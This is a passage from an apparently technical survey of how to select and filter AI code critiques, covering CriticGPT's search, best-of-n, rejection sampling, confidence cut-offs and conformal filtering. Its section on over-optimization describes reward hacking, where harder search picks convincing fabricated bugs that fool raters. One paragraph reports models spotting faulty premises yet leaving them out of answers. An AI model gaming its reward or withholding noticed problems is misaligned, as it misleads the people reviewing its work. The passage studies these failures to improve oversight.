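Another of the study's plots compares the share of inserted bugs that each critic caught (roughly 70% to 80%) with the share of its critiques on detected bugs that contractors rated comprehensive (roughly 45% to 70%). FSBS generally improved both figures for both models, which is evidence that the search helps with natural mistakes as well as inserted ones. CriticGPT's training, by contrast, had helped more with inserted bugs, and the researchers found that the critic had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were less common among those bugs. But both figures measure recall, so the plot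 cannot show whether the search did more than add claims.

### Which part of the search could move the frontier

For each program, only the highest-scoring critique at each length (two highlights, three highlights, and so on) can be selected. The length modifier determines which of these critiques is chosen but doesn't affect their quality, so changing it only moves the result along the frontier between recall and fabricated flaws.

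A better tradeoff would have to come from the search and the reward model, which determine the critiques on the list. Suppose half of a critic's four-claim critiques catch a certain bug and, independently, half contain a fabricated flaw. A developer samples two of these critiques, and a reward model picks the one with the higher score, adding a point for catching the bug, subtracting a point for a fabrication, and breaking ties at random. The chosen critique still makes four claims, but it catches the bug 69% of the time and contains a fabrication 31% of the time. If the scores were random, both figures would stay at 50%.

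FSBS can therefore improve a critic to the extent that the reward model separates good critiques from bad ones of the same length. It can help even CriticGPT, which was already trained towards high scores from the same kind of reward model. That training raises the average score of a single sample, but samples still vary, and the search takes advantage of that variation.

Some evidence suggests that the scores carry this kind of information. In work on ChatGPT training answers, McAleese and colleagues ranked tasks by the reward score of one sampled critique. Looking first at the tasks with high-scoring critiques raised the chance of catching a problem and lowered the rate of fabrications. A method that only traded one error for the other would have moved both rates in the same direction. However, this test compared critiques of different answers, while FSBS chooses between critiques of the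 same answer. High scores may have picked out answers with obvious flaws, which are easy to criticize correctly.

The comparison with ChatGPT is harder to interpret because the default CriticGPT combined special training with search. Its critiques were more comprehensive than ChatGPT's and had fewer spurious claims. But the training alone improved both precision and recall when CriticGPT was compared, without search, to a version of ChatGPT with similar training resources. It is therefore unclear how much the search added beyond longer critiques.

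McAleese and colleagues state that FSBS produces longer and more comprehensive critiques with a lower rate of fabrications or nitpicks. To test the reward model's contribution directly, one could force the trained critic to write critiques with two, three, four and five highlights, choose among them at random, and compare the result with FSBS at the same lengths. Any advantage FSBS still had would be due to the reward model. The published comparisons cover the trained critic with and without the full procedure, but not with forcing alone.

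The ratings also call for caution because the plot of the trade-off combines fabricated flaws with nitpicks. A critic could improve its position on the plot by dropping true but trivial comments while inventing as many bugs as before. CriticGPT does better than ChatGPT on a separate count of fabricated problems, but only at the default setting.

The other problem is that the contractors who judged the final critiques came from the same pool as those whose ratings trained the reward model. If these contractors tend to believe certain plausible but false claims, the reward model will learn to score such claims highly, the search will select critiques that contain them, and the final ratings will not reveal the error. The descriptions of known bugs protect only the recall measurements from this problem. On this evidence, FSBS probably moves the frontier outward somewhat, but the evidence that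 a usable trade-off exists is stronger than the evidence for the size of any improvement.

### Limits of the evidence

FSBS forces a highlight at the start, so each of the 28 candidates contains at least one. Unless the critic quotes a passage only to approve of it, the procedure as described always returns at least one criticism. For a program without flaws, the best possible result is a single nitpick or invented problem. The tests of the trade-off did not reveal this because they used programs with known bugs. When OpenAI looked for problems in answers that raters had marked "flawless", it used CriticGPT without FSBS, and that version did not have to report any. Anyone who wanted to run FSBS on ordinary code would first need a way to decide whether a critique is necessary. Saunders and colleagues met the same difficulty when they made their model criticize perfect answers.

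The programs were also short. In the training data, the average answer was 300 to 400 tokens long, and 95% of answers with inserted bugs were no longer than 660 tokens. The tests did not involve multiple files or searching a repository. Each forced claim also starts from a quoted passage, so forcing another quotation is not an obvious way to find a mistake spread over many parts of an answer. OpenAI acknowledges that real mistakes may be spread out in this way, while the work dealt with errors that a critic can point out in one place.

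The reward model can be no more reliable than the ratings it is trained on. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, which is the judgment the reward model learns to predict. They agreed more when they had a description of an inserted bug, and such cases made up most of the training data. McAleese and colleagues trained other critics using only comparisons on unmodified code. In automated tests with GPT-4 as the judge, these critics did far worse on both inserted and detected bugs. The researchers suspect that disagreement among the raters produced a worse reward model. A developer who used FSBS with noisier ratings might get longer critiques without the filtering meant to keep them accurate.

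Even with good ratings, the filtering left a rate of nitpicks and fabricated bugs that the researchers describe as "still quite high".

FSBS also uses much more computing power than the critics it is compared with. It samples 28 critiques for each program, although the later ones reuse earlier text, and scores them all. CriticGPT and ChatGPT without search each write one. Giving ChatGPT the same search makes the comparison between the two models fairer, but it does not show that FSBS is the best use of 28 samples. A developer could instead sample 28 independent critiques and apply the same final formula, or keep the claims that recur. More search is not necessarily better either, because a wider search is more likely to find critiques that the reward model scores too highly. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) examines this problem for beam search in general.

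The study does not show that FSBS helps people make better decisions. In one experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, without running the code. A model's critiques did not help them significantly. But that model was an early critic that wrote a single critique without FSBS, and the researchers did not seriously test whether more computing power would have changed the outcome. They note that the critics could not spot the bugs in these solutions, and selecting among sampled critiques cannot recover a flaw that none of them mentions.

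### Later work

No one appears to have published a reproduction or an open implementation of FSBS. The algorithm is simple to implement, but it needs a critic that writes in the highlight format and a reward model trained on ratings of critiques. OpenAI did not release its dataset, which came from data used to train the production version of ChatGPT.

Later research on critics for code has often concentrated on training. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Xie, Chen and colleagues trained a critic to write feedback that helps a fixed model correct its programs. After training, they used more computing power to run repeated rounds of critique and revision, which gave relative improvements of up to 106.1% on difficult programming benchmarks. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) describes small critics that give coding agents high-level advice every five or ten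 steps. These critics learned from examples and preference data built with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and raised the share of SWE-Bench Verified tasks that six agents solved by 5.6% to 16.0%.

Both projects judge a critic by whether the program ends up correct. This avoids relying on raters who cannot recognize a false claim, but it gives little information about fabrication. An invented bug does not affect the result if the model revising the code ignores it, though a human reader would still have spent time checking it.

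Newer models still require choosing a balance between recall and precision. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares its review system with the coding agent Claude Code. Running on Claude 4.6 Opus or Qwen3.7-Max, Claude Code had a recall of 23% to 29% and a precision of 7% to 8%. With the newer Claude 4.8 Opus, its recall was 13% and its precision 16%. OpenCodeReview's configurations had a recall of 12% to 20% and a higher precision, at 25% to 38%. These figures depend on an answer key and may understate precision, but they show the same pattern of finding more real flaws while reporting many more false ones.

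OpenAI has moved on from CriticGPT. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) credits CriticGPT with shaping its methods but says it "was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The paper's reviewer can read a whole repository and run code. Developers use written guidelines to adjust how much it reports, from only the most critical and certain problems to as many findings as possible.

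## Best-of-n and rejection sampling of whole critiques

FSBS builds critiques in rounds. Two simpler methods sample complete critiques and choose among them. Best-of-*n* samples *n* critiques, scores each one (with a reward model, for example) and returns the highest-scoring one. Rejection sampling applies a fixed test, such as a minimum score, and returns the first critique that passes. If none passes within a set number of tries, it returns nothing.

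Papers do not always distinguish best-of-*n* from rejection sampling. Saunders and colleagues, for instance, use "rejection sampling" to mean keeping the best of several critiques. The distinction matters because best-of-*n* always returns a critique, even for a flawless answer. If every critique alleges at least one flaw, best-of-*n* has a false-alarm rate of 100% for any *n*.

### The arithmetic of staying silent

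Suppose each critique passes the test with probability *a*, independently of the others. Without a limit on tries, rejection sampling needs 1/*a* samples on average. The probability that *n* samples all fail is (1 − *a*)^*n*. If *a* is 0.25, the average is four samples, but the first eight will all fail about 10% of the time.

Critiques should pass more often when the answer is flawed. Suppose 30% pass on flawed answers and 5% on sound ones.

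| Limit on samples | Flawed answers that get a critique | Sound answers that get a critique | Average samples per sound answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 76% | 19% | 3.7 |
| 8 | 94% | 34% | 6.7 |
| 16 | 99.7% | 56% | 11.2 |
| None | 100% | 100% | 20.0 |

With a limit of four samples, rejection sampling returns no critique for 81% of sound answers and 24% of flawed ones, whereas best-of-4 would criticize every answer. If one answer in ten is flawed, 31% of the critiques returned by rejection sampling concern flawed answers, compared with 10% under best-of-4. Removing the limit eliminates this advantage, because the critic eventually writes a critique that passes.

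A stricter score threshold combined with more samples can raise recall and reduce fabricated flaws. If critiques pass 10% of the time on flawed answers and 0.5% of the time on sound ones, sampling up to 16 critiques per answer yields a passing critique for 81% of flawed answers and 8% of sound ones. This requires more compute, and it works only if very high scores separate real flaws from fabricated ones better than middling scores do.

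A developer can also combine the two methods by sampling *n* critiques, taking the best, and withholding it if its score is below the pass mark. This returns no critique for exactly the same answers as rejection sampling with a limit of *n* samples, but otherwise it returns the highest-scoring critique instead of the first acceptable one.

Withholding critiques can make a critic look better than it is. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) points out that dropping findings raises precision whenever the rule for dropping them correlates with error, and that precision does not show how many of the dropped findings were real.

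### What happens when a critic reads the same program eight times

Real samples are not independent, because a critic that overlooks a bug once will often overlook it again. Dong (2026) measured the effect in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. GPT-5.6 Terra read each program eight times, and a program counted as flagged if, in any reading, the model graded a finding serious enough to block the code. This amounts to rejection sampling with the critic's own severity grade as the test.

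The first set consisted of short Python functions that had passed their visible tests. Hidden tests showed which were defective. One reading flagged 10.7% of the defective functions. Eight readings together flagged 30.0% of the defective functions and 16.0% of the correct ones. If the readings had been independent, they would have flagged about 60% of the defective functions. The eighth reading still added 1.9 points of recall.

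On scientific code, a single reading flagged 61.7% of defective programs and 19.8% of correct ones. Eight readings raised these figures to 72.8% and 36.0%, adding 11 points of recall and 16 points of false alarms. Flagging a random fifth of the programs that passed the first reading would have produced the same increase in false alarms and a recall of about 69%. The seven extra readings therefore beat random flagging by only three or four points in recall, well within the margin of error.

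Some of the missing recall was probably unattainable. Models from three families all failed to flag 57 of the 110 defective functions, and two AI raters judged that 44 of these failed on behavior the task description did not settle. Sampling more critiques would not reliably reveal such defects, however many were drawn.

The choice of test can matter more than the number of samples, and a test that suits one critic can make another flag almost nothing. When only blocking findings counted, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also with eight readings, flagged 3.6% of defective functions and 3.3% of correct ones. When any finding counted, it flagged 59.1% of defective functions and 34.0% of correct ones. The same change raised GPT-5.6 Terra's rates only from 30.0% to 34.5% for defective functions and from 16.0% to 19.3% for correct ones.

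### How Saunders and colleagues ranked critiques

Scoring a critic's own critiques goes back to Saunders and colleagues, who trained one model to write summaries, criticize them and answer two yes-or-no questions. The first, "critiqueability", is whether an answer has any flaws, and the second, "helpfulness", is whether a particular critique is valid and useful. The score for each is the model's probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A developer can use critiqueability to decide whether to request a critique, and helpfulness to decide whether to show it.

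In the main experiment, the model wrote eight critiques of each summary at temperatures from 0 to 1. The researchers removed duplicates, sorted the rest by helpfulness and showed them with their scores to a person, who made the final selection.

In one group of summaries, the writers had planted a flaw so they could check whether other people's criticisms were valid. People who saw the model's critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people working alone. They also made 0.96 valid criticisms per summary, compared with 0.62. The share of criticisms that were valid hardly changed, at 71% with help and 73% without, which implies that invalid criticisms also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

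The researchers used best-of-*n* when the model revised its own summaries. Revisions based on a critique beat revisions made without one only when the critique was the most helpful of several. A larger *n* seemed to help, but the results were noisy. Writing several revisions without critiques and keeping the one with the best critiqueability score appeared to work better with similar computing power.

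### Knowing that an answer is bad without naming the flaw

A model may be able to tell that an answer is poor but unable to say why. To measure this gap, Saunders and colleagues sampled two answers to a question and chose between them in two ways. One kept the answer the model thought less likely to have a flaw. The other had the model criticize both answers and kept the one whose criticism a person judged less serious. For summaries, the model's yes-or-no judgment picked better answers than its critiques did, and larger models did not narrow the gap. The same was true of a logic puzzle, but critiques did better for addition and reading-comprehension questions.

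This gap limits what selection can achieve. Suppose a summary is flawed and the model is sure of it, but none of its critiques names the flaw. Continuing to sample until a critique passes will probably produce a fabricated claim. It would be better to report that the summary seems flawed without alleging anything specific.

Models sometimes notice a flaw but leave it out of their answer. *RPCBench* (2026) tested whether models that recommend products and other items point out faulty premises. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses from seven models, the model identified a faulty premise while reasoning but did not mention it in its final answer. Scoring only the final answers cannot recover these criticisms.

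Using a yes-or-no judgment to decide whether to ask for critiques also reduces recall. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A developer who asked for critiques only when the classifier predicted a bug would have missed those bugs.

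Some evidence, however, favors asking for a verdict first. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* compared a prompt that asked only for a verdict with one that also asked for an explanation and a fix. With the longer prompt, the share of correct programs that reviewers rejected rose by 5.4 percentage points, while the share of faulty programs they accepted barely changed. Having to describe a flaw seems to make a model more likely to report one. The increase in rejected correct programs was 2.2 points in one sensitivity analysis.

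Training can also make a critic too reluctant to report flaws. In *Critique-RL* (2025), critics rewarded only on the basis of another model's revised answers became too conservative and encouraged that model to leave its answers unchanged. The paper suggests that these rewards targeted helpfulness but not the ability to tell good answers from bad.

### Using critiques to choose which answers to review

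Critiques can also help decide which answers a person should review. In the test by McAleese and colleagues on "flawless" ChatGPT answers, reviewers substantially lowered the rating in 24% of the cases that CriticGPT had flagged, compared with 6% in the replication without critiques. Most of the tasks did not involve code, so they were outside the critic's training.

Two effects contribute to the difference. The critic selects answers that are worse than average, and its critiques then direct reviewers to the alleged problems, or perhaps lead them to rate minor problems as serious. Having other reviewers check the same answers without the critiques would separate these effects. The experiment also doesn't measure recall, because nobody established how many serious flaws remained in the answers that CriticGPT passed.

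In the same study, ranking tasks by critique score raised the catch rate and cut fabrications. Ranking lets reviewers skip answers whose critiques look weak, whereas best-of-*n* has to return a critique for every answer. The drawback of ranking is that reviewers may never examine flaws in low-ranked answers.

### Why a harder search can favor convincing inventions

A reward model predicts which critique raters will prefer, and raters sometimes prefer a false one. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor answer. The more critiques a developer samples, the more likely one of them is a fabrication that the reward model scores too highly.

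Suppose that, for a certain flawed program, 30% of a critic's critiques identify the bug, 69% are plainly weak, and 1% contain a fabrication so convincing that the reward model scores it above everything else. Best-of-*n* then gives these results:

| *n* | Identifies the bug | Convincing fabrication | Plainly weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 69% |
| 4 | 73% | 4% | 23% |
| 10 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
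| 16 | 85% | 15% | under 1% |
| 64 | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| 256 | 8% | 92% | 0% |

Up to ten samples, the search mostly replaces weak critiques with correct ones, but beyond that it mostly replaces correct critiques with fabrications. A minimum score would not help, because the convincing fabrications would pass it.

Researchers call this over-optimization, or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it for general assistant answers in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used them to select answers. As *n* grew, the gold score of the selected answers first rose and then fell.

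To compare amounts of search, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected outputs depart from the model's usual ones. For best-of-*n* they calculated it as

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

with natural logarithms. This is 0.64 for *n* = 4, 2.37 for *n* = 28 and about 10 for *n* = 60,000. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score followed the curve *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *α* reflects the early benefit of selection and *β* the damage from over-optimization. They chose this formula from data up to *n* = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and disappears at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If a critic's best setting were *n* = 28, for example, the entire gain would be gone at about *n* = 35,000.

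The divergence formula is not always exact. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can stay at or below log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit, for instance when a model has only two equally likely outputs. A critic that keeps repeating a few complaints similarly stops changing its selection long before the formula suggests.

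Random error in the scores is not enough to explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues consider a score equal to true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with the same variance, a critique that scores two points above average is, on average, one point above average in true quality. Stronger selection then raises true quality by less than it raises the scores, but still raises it. The gold score can fall only if the errors have another form, such as the rare but extreme ones in the table.

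Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, 2025) compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under certain conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as *n* increases or reverses exactly once. A developer who has found a peak therefore does not need to look for a higher one at larger *n*.

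### Remedies, and what they leave unsolved

The simplest remedy is to stop near the peak. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the peak using outputs whose true quality is known, which for a critic means critiques whose claims experts have checked. They also recommend soft best-of-*n*, which selects each output with a probability proportional to e^(*λ* × score), so it does not always pick the top one. With *λ* = 1 and two critiques that score 2 and 1, it picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time.

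A better-trained reward model allows a harder search, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the training data. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would raise the gain by about 40%. They tested the relationship with up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-8,192, and it held even when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

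Another approach penalizes unusual outputs, because a reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. A large prediction error indicates an atypical answer, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the answer's score. On grade-school math problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-*n* peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at *n* = 512, where the penalized version reached 81.1%. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, ordinary best-of-*n* fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, but with the penalty it fell only to 11.0%. Selecting by the penalty alone, without the reward score, gave 22.1%.

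These studies tested selection on answers, and the results may not apply to critiques. A rare bug may require an unusual critique, so penalizing unusual text could lower recall on the flaws people are most likely to miss. A fabrication in the critic's ordinary style would receive no penalty.

More training data also solves only part of the problem. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, the gold model represents the raters, so the failure they measure is a mismatch between the reward model and the raters' preferences. For critics, there is also a mismatch between those preferences and the truth. More comparisons average out random disagreement among raters, but even a perfect model of their preferences will give a high score to a false claim that most raters believe. Exposing such a claim requires outside evidence, such as the result of running the program.

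### When one false claim spoils a critique

Both methods accept or reject a critique as a whole, so longer critiques are less likely to be accepted. Suppose each claim independently has a 70% chance of being right, and a perfect test accepts only critiques without a false claim. One-claim critiques pass 70% of the time, four-claim critiques 24% and eight-claim critiques 6%. The average number of samples needed to get one that passes rises from 1.4 to 4.2 and then to 17. If the critic always made eight claims and the limit was four samples per answer, rejection sampling would return nothing for 79% of answers.

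Best-of-*n* always returns a critique, but it returns the false claims along with the true ones. It also cannot combine critiques. If one sample contains a security hole and another a rounding error, the reader sees only one of them unless a single critique contains both. In the example, an eight-claim critique that fails the test still contains about 5.5 correct claims on average. Rejecting the critique discards them all, whereas a method that judged each claim separately could keep them and remove only the 2.5 false ones.

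## Confidence thresholds on individual claims

A threshold on individual claims can keep the correct claims in a critique that also contains wrong ones. The critic or another model scores how likely each claim is to be right, and software drops those below the threshold. If no claim passes, the reader sees an empty review, which is the correct result for an answer without flaws.

Suppose a set of programs contains 100 real flaws. A critic makes 160 claims, each with a stated confidence, and 80 of them correctly identify different flaws.

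| Cut-off | Claims kept | Right | False | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 80 | 80 | 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 120 | 72 | 48 | 60% | 72% |
| 80% | 80 | 56 | 24 | 70% | 56% |
| 90% | 40 | 34 | 6 | 85% | 34% |

A cut-off of 90% removes 74 false claims and 46 real flaws.

This critic is overconfident. Of its 40 claims with confidence between 80% and 90%, only 22 (55%) are right. Scores are calibrated if, for example, claims scored at 80% are right 80% of the time. With calibrated scores, a cut-off of 80% would give a precision of at least 80%, but here it gives 70%.

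Calibrated confidence scores let the user predict precision, but the best available trade-off between precision and recall depends only on how the scores rank the claims. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) illustrates the difference with an imaginary code reviewer that gives every submission 70% confidence, which could be accurate on average but would not help anyone decide which submissions to trust.

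### Where the scores come from

The simplest source of a confidence score is the critic itself, which a developer can ask to state a number with each claim. Models differ widely in how accurate these numbers are. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and random guessing with 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst at 0.367, worse than Google's older 2.5 models.

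Later models can still be badly overconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometry. It put its chance of resolving each one at 61.7% on average, but resolved 10.3%. Its estimates still ranked a resolved conjecture above an unresolved one about 71% of the time (AUROC 0.714), so a cut-off would have been useful even though the estimates were far too high. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a question-answering test, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated. These studies asked models about their own answers, and confidence in a claim about someone else's work may behave differently.

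Stated confidence also tends to cluster on a few round numbers. *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings* (2026) had a model match software requirements to related material and state its confidence in each match. Keeping only matches at 100% raised precision from 18.7% to 33.8% and lowered recall from 39.2% to 28.7%. But most confidence values were 90%, 95% or 100%, so cut-offs below 90% made almost no difference and the user had few distinct settings.

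A cut-off that suits one model may not suit another. *APTInvestBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that investigate cyberattacks, removed every claim with confidence below 0.9. This preserved 99.3% of the citation coverage in GPT-6 Astra's reports but only 46.4% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. The test did not establish which of the removed claims were wrong.

Token probabilities give a finer scale. The probability of a claim's wording is a poor guide, because a true claim can be phrased in many ways, each of them unlikely. A better method is to ask the model whether the claim is right and use the probability of "yes", as Saunders and colleagues did for their helpfulness score. However, many commercial providers do not reveal these probabilities, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF distorts them. Some work on code uses older open models. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence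 Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), for example, measured the precision of revisions by CodeLlama-70B and Llama-3.1-70B at a series of confidence cut-offs. In one test, the highest cut-offs excluded every revision.

A developer can also train a scorer on expert-labelled claims to tell true claims from false ones, but its probabilities may be wrong for a critic or kind of program that wasn't in the training data. *E-valuator* (2025) points out that the scores of such verifiers, whether trained or prompted, don't guarantee an error rate for decisions based on them.

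Training can instead target the model's stated confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) rewarded justified confidence and penalized confident errors. It found that the pretrained model already had the relevant signal, and that training made its stated confidence reflect that signal better. Training did more than rescale confidence, because it specifically reduced overconfident errors. If training lowers confidence in false claims but not in true ones, it changes how the claims rank, which can improve the tradeoff between recall and fabricated flaws.

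The last source is the share of "yes" verdicts when the model judges the same claim or answer repeatedly. Even a unanimous verdict can be wrong. Nie and colleagues had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b judge 100 valid competition proofs 16 times each, and the cut-off they derived implies that the model rejected at least two of these valid proofs all 16 times.

### Setting a cut-off under an error limit

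Because the scores are rarely calibrated, a developer has to choose the cut-off by testing it on labelled work. The one-sided rule of Nie and colleagues does this for whole proofs. In their notation, where a valid proof is the positive class, a checker *V* should

maximize TNR(*V*) subject to FNR(*V*) ≤ *τ*.

The checker should reject as many flawed proofs as possible while rejecting at most a fraction *τ* of valid ones. If it rejects every proof whose score reaches a cut-off *t*, lowering *t* rejects more proofs of both kinds. The best cut-off is therefore the lowest one that keeps rejections of valid proofs within the limit. Finding it requires only valid proofs. With 100 valid proofs and a limit of 5%, the developer lowers the cut-off until one more step would reject a sixth valid proof.

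A proof's score is the highest score among the critic's claims about it, because one serious error is enough to invalidate the proof. A critic that proposes more flaws therefore needs a stricter cut-off to stay within the same limit on false rejections. Suppose each false claim has a 2% chance of passing the cut-off, independently of the others. A sound proof then has about a 10% chance of rejection if the critic makes five false claims about it, and about a 33% chance if it makes 20.

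### Why a limit met in testing may fail later

A cut-off that rejects exactly 5% of the tuning proofs may reject more than 5% of new ones, because the tuning proofs may happen to be easy to recognize as valid. The risk is greater if the developer tries many cut-offs and picks the one that looks best.

To guard against this, Nie and colleagues wanted at most a 10% chance that the true false-alarm rate would exceed the limit. They set the cut-off on 100 valid proofs that shared no problems with the test set. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the checker would reject two or fewer of the 100 proofs about 12% of the time, and one or none about 4% of the time. They could therefore allow only one rejection for a 5% limit and, by the same reasoning, five for a 10% limit.

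| Limit | Votes needed to reject | Valid test proofs rejected | Flawed test proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | more than 16 of 16 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 58 |
| 10% | 15 of 16 | 1 of 50 | 17 of 58 (29%) |

At the 5% limit on rejecting valid proofs, no proof could reach the cut-off, because at least two valid proofs had received 16 rejections out of 16. The checker therefore passed every proof, including the flawed ones. When the researchers had chosen cut-offs on the test proofs themselves, the same voting method seemed to catch 38% of flawed proofs at the 5% limit and 46% at the 10% limit. Judging one alleged error at a time gave better scores, which caught 45 of the 58 flawed proofs at the 5% limit while rejecting two of the 50 valid ones.

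Coarse scores cause the same problem in other settings. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that warns when an AI agent is likely to fail. With false alarms limited to 10%, the monitor gave no warnings in 25 of its 48 test runs, because too many successful agents had reached the highest risk level. In another run, the false-alarm rate on new data was 11.2%.

A larger tuning set makes it less likely that chance produces a poor cut-off, but it does not help if the new work differs in kind from the tuning set. The valid proofs in Putnam100 are official solutions, whereas a critic in use would mostly read proofs by AI models, which may look more suspicious even when they are valid. Changes to the prompt can also make a critic stricter or more lenient. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more elaborate prompts could make models reject correct code much more often. *Prior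 Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that models become more lenient when their context includes earlier rounds of checking and repair. A developer who changes the model, the prompt or the surrounding conversation should therefore set the cut-off again.

### Conformal filtering

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a guarantee for new ones. It works with any model, including one whose confidence is badly calibrated. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, used it to sample answers until the set was likely to contain an acceptable one, and to identify phrases within them that were likely to be correct. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, turned it into a way to remove doubtful claims from a single output:

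1. Collect *n* outputs, split each into claims, and label every claim right or wrong.
2. Score every claim.
3. For each output, find the lowest safe cut-off, meaning that all the claims left at that cut-off, or any stricter one, are right.
4. Sort these *n* cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the acceptable error rate.
5. Apply that cut-off to new outputs.

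Suppose a critique has a true claim with a score of 0.9, a false one with 0.8 and a true one with 0.6. Its safe cut-off is just above 0.8, which sacrifices the last true claim. With 99 such critiques and *α* = 10%, the developer uses the 90th-lowest safe cut-off. The safe cut-off of a new critique is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so there is a 90% chance that the chosen cut-off is strict enough. In general,

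1 − *α* ≤ P(every remaining claim is right) ≤ 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1).

The argument assumes that the old and new outputs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. Outputs from the same model and prompt on randomly drawn tasks meet this condition. The guarantee also holds only on average. The error rate could be 2% on short programs and 30% on long ones, and some calibration sets can give a cut-off that misses the target. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split sets of 50 outputs in half, using one half to set the cut-off and the other to test it. The share of outputs without errors matched the target on average, with a standard deviation across splits of about nine percentage points.

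In tests on GPT-4, the filter raised the share of biographies without a false claim from about 25% to 80%, but it removed about half the claims. For mathematics problems, the share of outputs without a false claim rose by about 15 points, and the filter removed only about 10% of the claims.

The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random numbers, but the cut-off would then be so strict that few claims survived. The score therefore determines how useful the result is. Mohri and Hashimoto got particularly good results by counting how often a claim recurred in five other samples. For a critic, the guarantee limits false claims but sets no minimum for recall, so an empty critique always satisfies it.

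It also depends on accurate labels. If experts mistake a convincing fabrication for a real flaw during calibration, the method will treat similar fabrications as correct. When claims build on one another, removing one can leave another without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) handles this by filtering claims according to a graph of their logical dependencies, but *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes that such a graph may be unavailable in practice.

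A guarantee that holds for a particular calibration set, and not just on average, needs more data. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) considers a developer who compares ten cut-offs and wants 90% confidence that at most 10% of the accepted answers are wrong. The developer needs at least 44 accepted examples, even if all of them are correct. Dividing the 10% chance that the guarantee fails among ten cut-offs leaves 1% for each, and 44 is the smallest n for which 0.9^n is below 1%.

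No one appears to have published a conformal filter for code-review comments. The closest methods judge whole outputs. *E-valuator* limits the share of successful agent runs that a verifier wrongly flags. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) limits the share of a model's verdicts that are wrong. It searches the web when the model is uncertain and passes the case to a person if the model is still uncertain. *E-valuator*'s limit is more robust to changes in the workload because a false-alarm rate, unlike precision, does not depend on how many of the answers are flawed.

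### A numerical cut-off in code review

*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports results before and after filtering individual comments. The tests used code changes that had caused costly faults at a company with nearly 400 million daily users. The reviewing model rated each of its own comments from 1 to 7 on whether it was a nitpick and whether it described a fake problem, with lower scores for worse comments. The system discarded any comment that scored 4 or less on either question. The table gives results for the open model Llama 3.1 405B with four ways of choosing which code to show it.

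| Code shown to the model | Key bugs found, before → after | Irrelevant or wrong comments, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines | 23.7% → 17.0% | 96.7% → 89.7% |
| Enclosing function | 31.9% → 22.2% | 97.0% → 88.2% |
| Code that tracks assigned variables | 37.0% → 33.3% | 94.4% → 92.0% |
| The same, plus the values used and functions called | 39.3% → 32.6% | 94.5% → 92.7% |

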